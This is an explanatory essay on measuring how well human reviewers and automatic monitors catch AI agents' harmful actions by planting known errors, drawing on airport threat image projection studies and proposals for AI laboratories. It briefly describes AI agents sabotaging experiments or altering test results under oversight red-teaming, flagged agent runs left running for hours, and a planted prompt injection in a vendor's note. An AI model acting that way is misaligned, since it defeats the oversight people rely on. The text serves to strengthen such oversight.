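The tester first collects cases with known answers, such as past incidents, mistakes that staff have already corrected, and invented cases that an independent expert has checked. It helps to make the cases in pairs. To test their automatic monitor, Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 pairs of tasks, each with a malicious version and a matching harmless one. For the invoice case, a pair could be two requests to send report.csv to the auditor, where one file contains raw rows and the other contains only totals. A reviewer who refuses both probably isn't judging the files' contents.

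The test set should include things that are missing as well as things that are wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may also find omissions hard to catch, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. For example, an agent's final report might not mention two invoices that the agent never found.

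A fair test also needs many different errors. In the programming experiment, success rates ranged from 8% on one defect to 75% on another, and the researchers' pilot hadn't revealed this difference. If they had used only the billing task, they could have concluded that people catch most silent defects.

Next, the tester mixes the cases into ordinary work at a realistic rate. The reviewer in the running example already sees nine harmful actions among 108, so one planted action a day would barely change the mix. Collecting 100 results would take 100 working days, or about five months. A realistic rate becomes impractical when real errors are rarer. If one case in 1,000 is bad and a reviewer handles 100 a day, planting errors at the same rate would add one every ten working days, and 100 results would take about four years. The tester then has to plant errors more often and treat the catch rate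 as an overestimate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

The system must also make planted cases safe. If a reviewer approves a planted leak, the software has to block the message and keep the case out of the organisation's real records.

The results should always include both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. Litvak's study didn't measure false alarms, so an AI system that objected to every sentence could have scored very well. Most of the harmless cases are already in the queue, and a second person can recheck a sample of the refusals to see how many were mistaken. The tester should also plant some harmless cases that look suspicious, since a nervous reviewer will wrongly refuse those.

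To compare two layouts, the tester shows the same facts and cases on both screens, as Hossain and colleagues did with their last two screens, and assigns reviewers to the screens at random. If a new screen adds the file's origin and also moves the buttons, either change could explain a better result. Testing whether to add a fact requires a separate comparison in which the screens differ only in that fact.

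Some planted cases should come with a wrong AI summary, a test that Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next study. In the invoice case, the summary could state that report.csv contains only totals, while the linked log shows raw rows. Other reviewers would see the same case with no summary. If they catch the leak more often, the wrong summary is making reviewers less likely to notice it, and the designer can weigh that harm against the benefit of summaries in ordinary cases.

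Finally, the tester repeats the test with new cases after several weeks of normal use, when the screen has become routine. The tester also repeats it when the AI model changes, because the new model may make different mistakes.

### What airports learned from projected weapons

Airports have tested reviewers this way for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored x-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. The projections measure performance and make threat images less rare, which should help screeners stay alert.

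Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

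Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 projected threats per screener. That reliability is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 threats per screener, depending on the half-year.

The number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose as screeners' scores improved, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Once most screeners catch around 90% of threats, their scores are too close together for the test to distinguish between them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the pictures. They suggest replacing the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%.

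Scores on projected threats predicted how well screeners caught real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through screening in their bags, and screeners caught 79%. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% better odds of catching the real item. Projection scores are therefore useful for comparing people or periods. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so the scores overstate the share of real threats they would find.

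One suspected reason was that the projections looked fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reported that 24% had visible flaws, based on screeners' ratings. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 screeners search 600 of these images. Screeners found a bomb about 6.5 percentage points more often when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. A bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe was no easier to find, perhaps because people notice the impossible position only after they have noticed the bomb.

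Odd angles occurred in about one image in six, so they raised the overall catch rate by only about one point. But the catch rate fell by about ten points when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out easy bags, those with little in them. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, but the system often projected threats onto nearly empty trays.

If this carries over to AI review, a tester should worry less about slightly unnatural wording than about planting errors in cases that are too simple. Raw invoice rows are much easier to spot in a five-line file than in a spreadsheet with 40 columns.

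The airport data lack a measure of false alarms, which is a large gap. The system counted only the total number of rejected bags, many of which contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers hadn't taken out. A screener who suspected every bag would have had a perfect score. A review screen for AI can avoid this problem by recording the reason for each rejection.

### How many planted cases are enough

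Suppose a reviewer misses two of 20 planted errors. Her observed miss rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so she could be catching almost every error or missing nearly a third of them. The interval narrows slowly as the number of planted errors grows.

| Planted errors | Misses | 95% interval for the true miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
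| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% |
| 500 | 50 | 8% to 13% |

A perfect score can also mislead. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. As a rule of thumb, after a reviewer catches n errors without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/n. That is 10% after 30 errors, and it takes about 300 to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%.

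Comparing two screens takes even more decisions than testing one. The rates of unsafe approvals on Hossain and colleagues' last two screens differed by about eight percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a tester would need about 460 independent decisions on harmful requests for each screen, but the study had 120.

Those 120 decisions weren't independent either, because each of 20 people made six of them, and a careless person tends to be careless repeatedly. With m decisions per person and a correlation ρ between one person's decisions, n decisions are worth about

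n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.2, the 120 decisions would be worth 60. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this. A team that simply adds up its clicks will think its results are more precise than they are. It usually learns more from ten extra reviewers than from the same number of extra decisions by the people it already has.

If each member of a four-person team receives one planted error per working day, each person has about 20 results after a month, far too few to rank anyone. The team has 80 results by then and 200 after ten weeks, and 200 is enough to tell whether it misses roughly a tenth of errors or a quarter. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an early airport study by Hofer and Schwaninger, likewise recommended pooling data and using a large, representative set of threats.

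Small teams can still find severe faults in a screen quickly. If a screen makes people miss half of all errors, a test with ten planted errors will produce at least two misses about 99% of the time. It also helps to discuss each miss with the reviewer, who may point out, for example, that the decisive fact was three clicks away.

### Tests proposed for AI laboratories

AI companies now use large numbers of agents in their own research, and people see very little of what those agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figures for its most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors there flag roughly 100,000 agent records a week, and after further automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of them.

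Apollo has tested the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who follow those monitors. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' activity and reporting the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss.

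Testing the whole chain matters because harmful actions can get past both the detector and the reviewer. In the running example, the detector catches 90% of harmful actions. If the reviewer then refuses 67.5% of those, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the log, the chain stops about 61% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.675). A test that began with the flagged actions would give 67.5%, because it would leave out the harmful actions the detector missed.

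Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed AI proposals among major decisions reserved for people, such as approving a large training run, and counting how many the decision-makers override. Because every planted proposal is flawed, the override rate measures how often decision-makers stop bad proposals. The company would still have to check how many good proposals they reject.

A test should also record the time until someone prevents the harm, because detecting a problem doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run wasn't stopped for another two and a half hours.

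Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose two other measures. In one, oversight red-teaming, a company instructs an AI to undermine its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or altering test results, and counts how many attempts its oversight catches. The company has to do this in a sealed copy of its systems, which makes the test safer but less realistic. The test also can't show how often an AI would try such things without instructions. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal concentrates on automatic oversight, so a company that wanted to test its staff would have to include them deliberately.

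The second measure, an oversight effectiveness retrospective, uses a random sample of AI outputs from a company's real work. For each output, the company records what review it had, whether AI helped with the review, what defects turned up, how serious they were and when someone found them. This avoids artificial cases, but it counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed outputs can also mislead. If a company sends its riskiest code to human reviewers, the reviewed code may have more defects even when review works well. Chan and colleagues expect companies to be wary of sharing these results, since they could expose weak oversight.

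Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, with what they call comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or code and studies it, then calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people have to explain, without using AI, the design, how the code behaves, why they made the main choices and what the results mean. Different people can answer different questions, but somebody has to understand each important part. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't.

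The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap, and repeated failures suspend the team's right to release anything. If a share f of the work would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability d is

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% is failing, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Samples of this size are enough to show that there is a problem, but not to estimate the failure rate precisely.

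Comprehension audits have been proposed but not yet tried at a real company. They also measure how well people understand a system, which is different from how well they catch errors in it. An engineer might explain a payment system perfectly and still miss a bug planted in it, just as the programmers missed bugs with the revealing output in front of them. Bodkin and colleagues want the process to be blameless and to have no effect on performance reviews, but a team whose release is on hold will still feel pressure. Audits would be most useful alongside planted errors, to show whether reviewers miss things because they don't understand the work.

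### Objections to planting errors

One objection to planting test cases is the time it takes. At three minutes a case, one planted action a day adds less than 1% to the 5.4 hours a reviewer needs for the 108 flags, but writing good cases takes longer. If each takes an expert half an hour, 100 cases take 50 hours, and the team will eventually have to replace them because reviewers will start to recognise them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its projected images every year.

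Reviewers may also resent being tricked, especially if managers use the results against them. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, but some airports also reward or penalise people according to their scores. With 20 planted cases per person, those rewards and penalties would depend mostly on luck. An organisation can tell reviewers in advance that some cases are planted, reveal each one after the decision, and use the misses to improve the review screen. But people who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how well reviewers detect real errors.

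The most serious objection to these tests is that artificial errors may not resemble the ones that matter. The same objection applies to much of the research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies in this field use mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Planting errors in real work is better because reviewers face their usual workload and distractions, but the tester can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Retrospectives can supply new kinds, since each real error that reviewers missed can be used in the next test.

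Planted cases can teach reviewers to dismiss real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected threat. A reviewer of AI actions could make the same mistake after refusing a suspicious email and reading "This was not a test". The message should include a warning that the danger may be real, and the case should stay on hold.

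Airports run covert tests with real objects to check the manual search as well as the x-ray screening. For an AI agent, a tester could hide text in a vendor's note that tells the agent to send an email, let the agent work on a copy of the invoices with invented data, and see whether anyone stops the email. This test takes a long time to prepare and gives only one result at a time, but it checks the detector, the screen, the reviewer and the stop button together.
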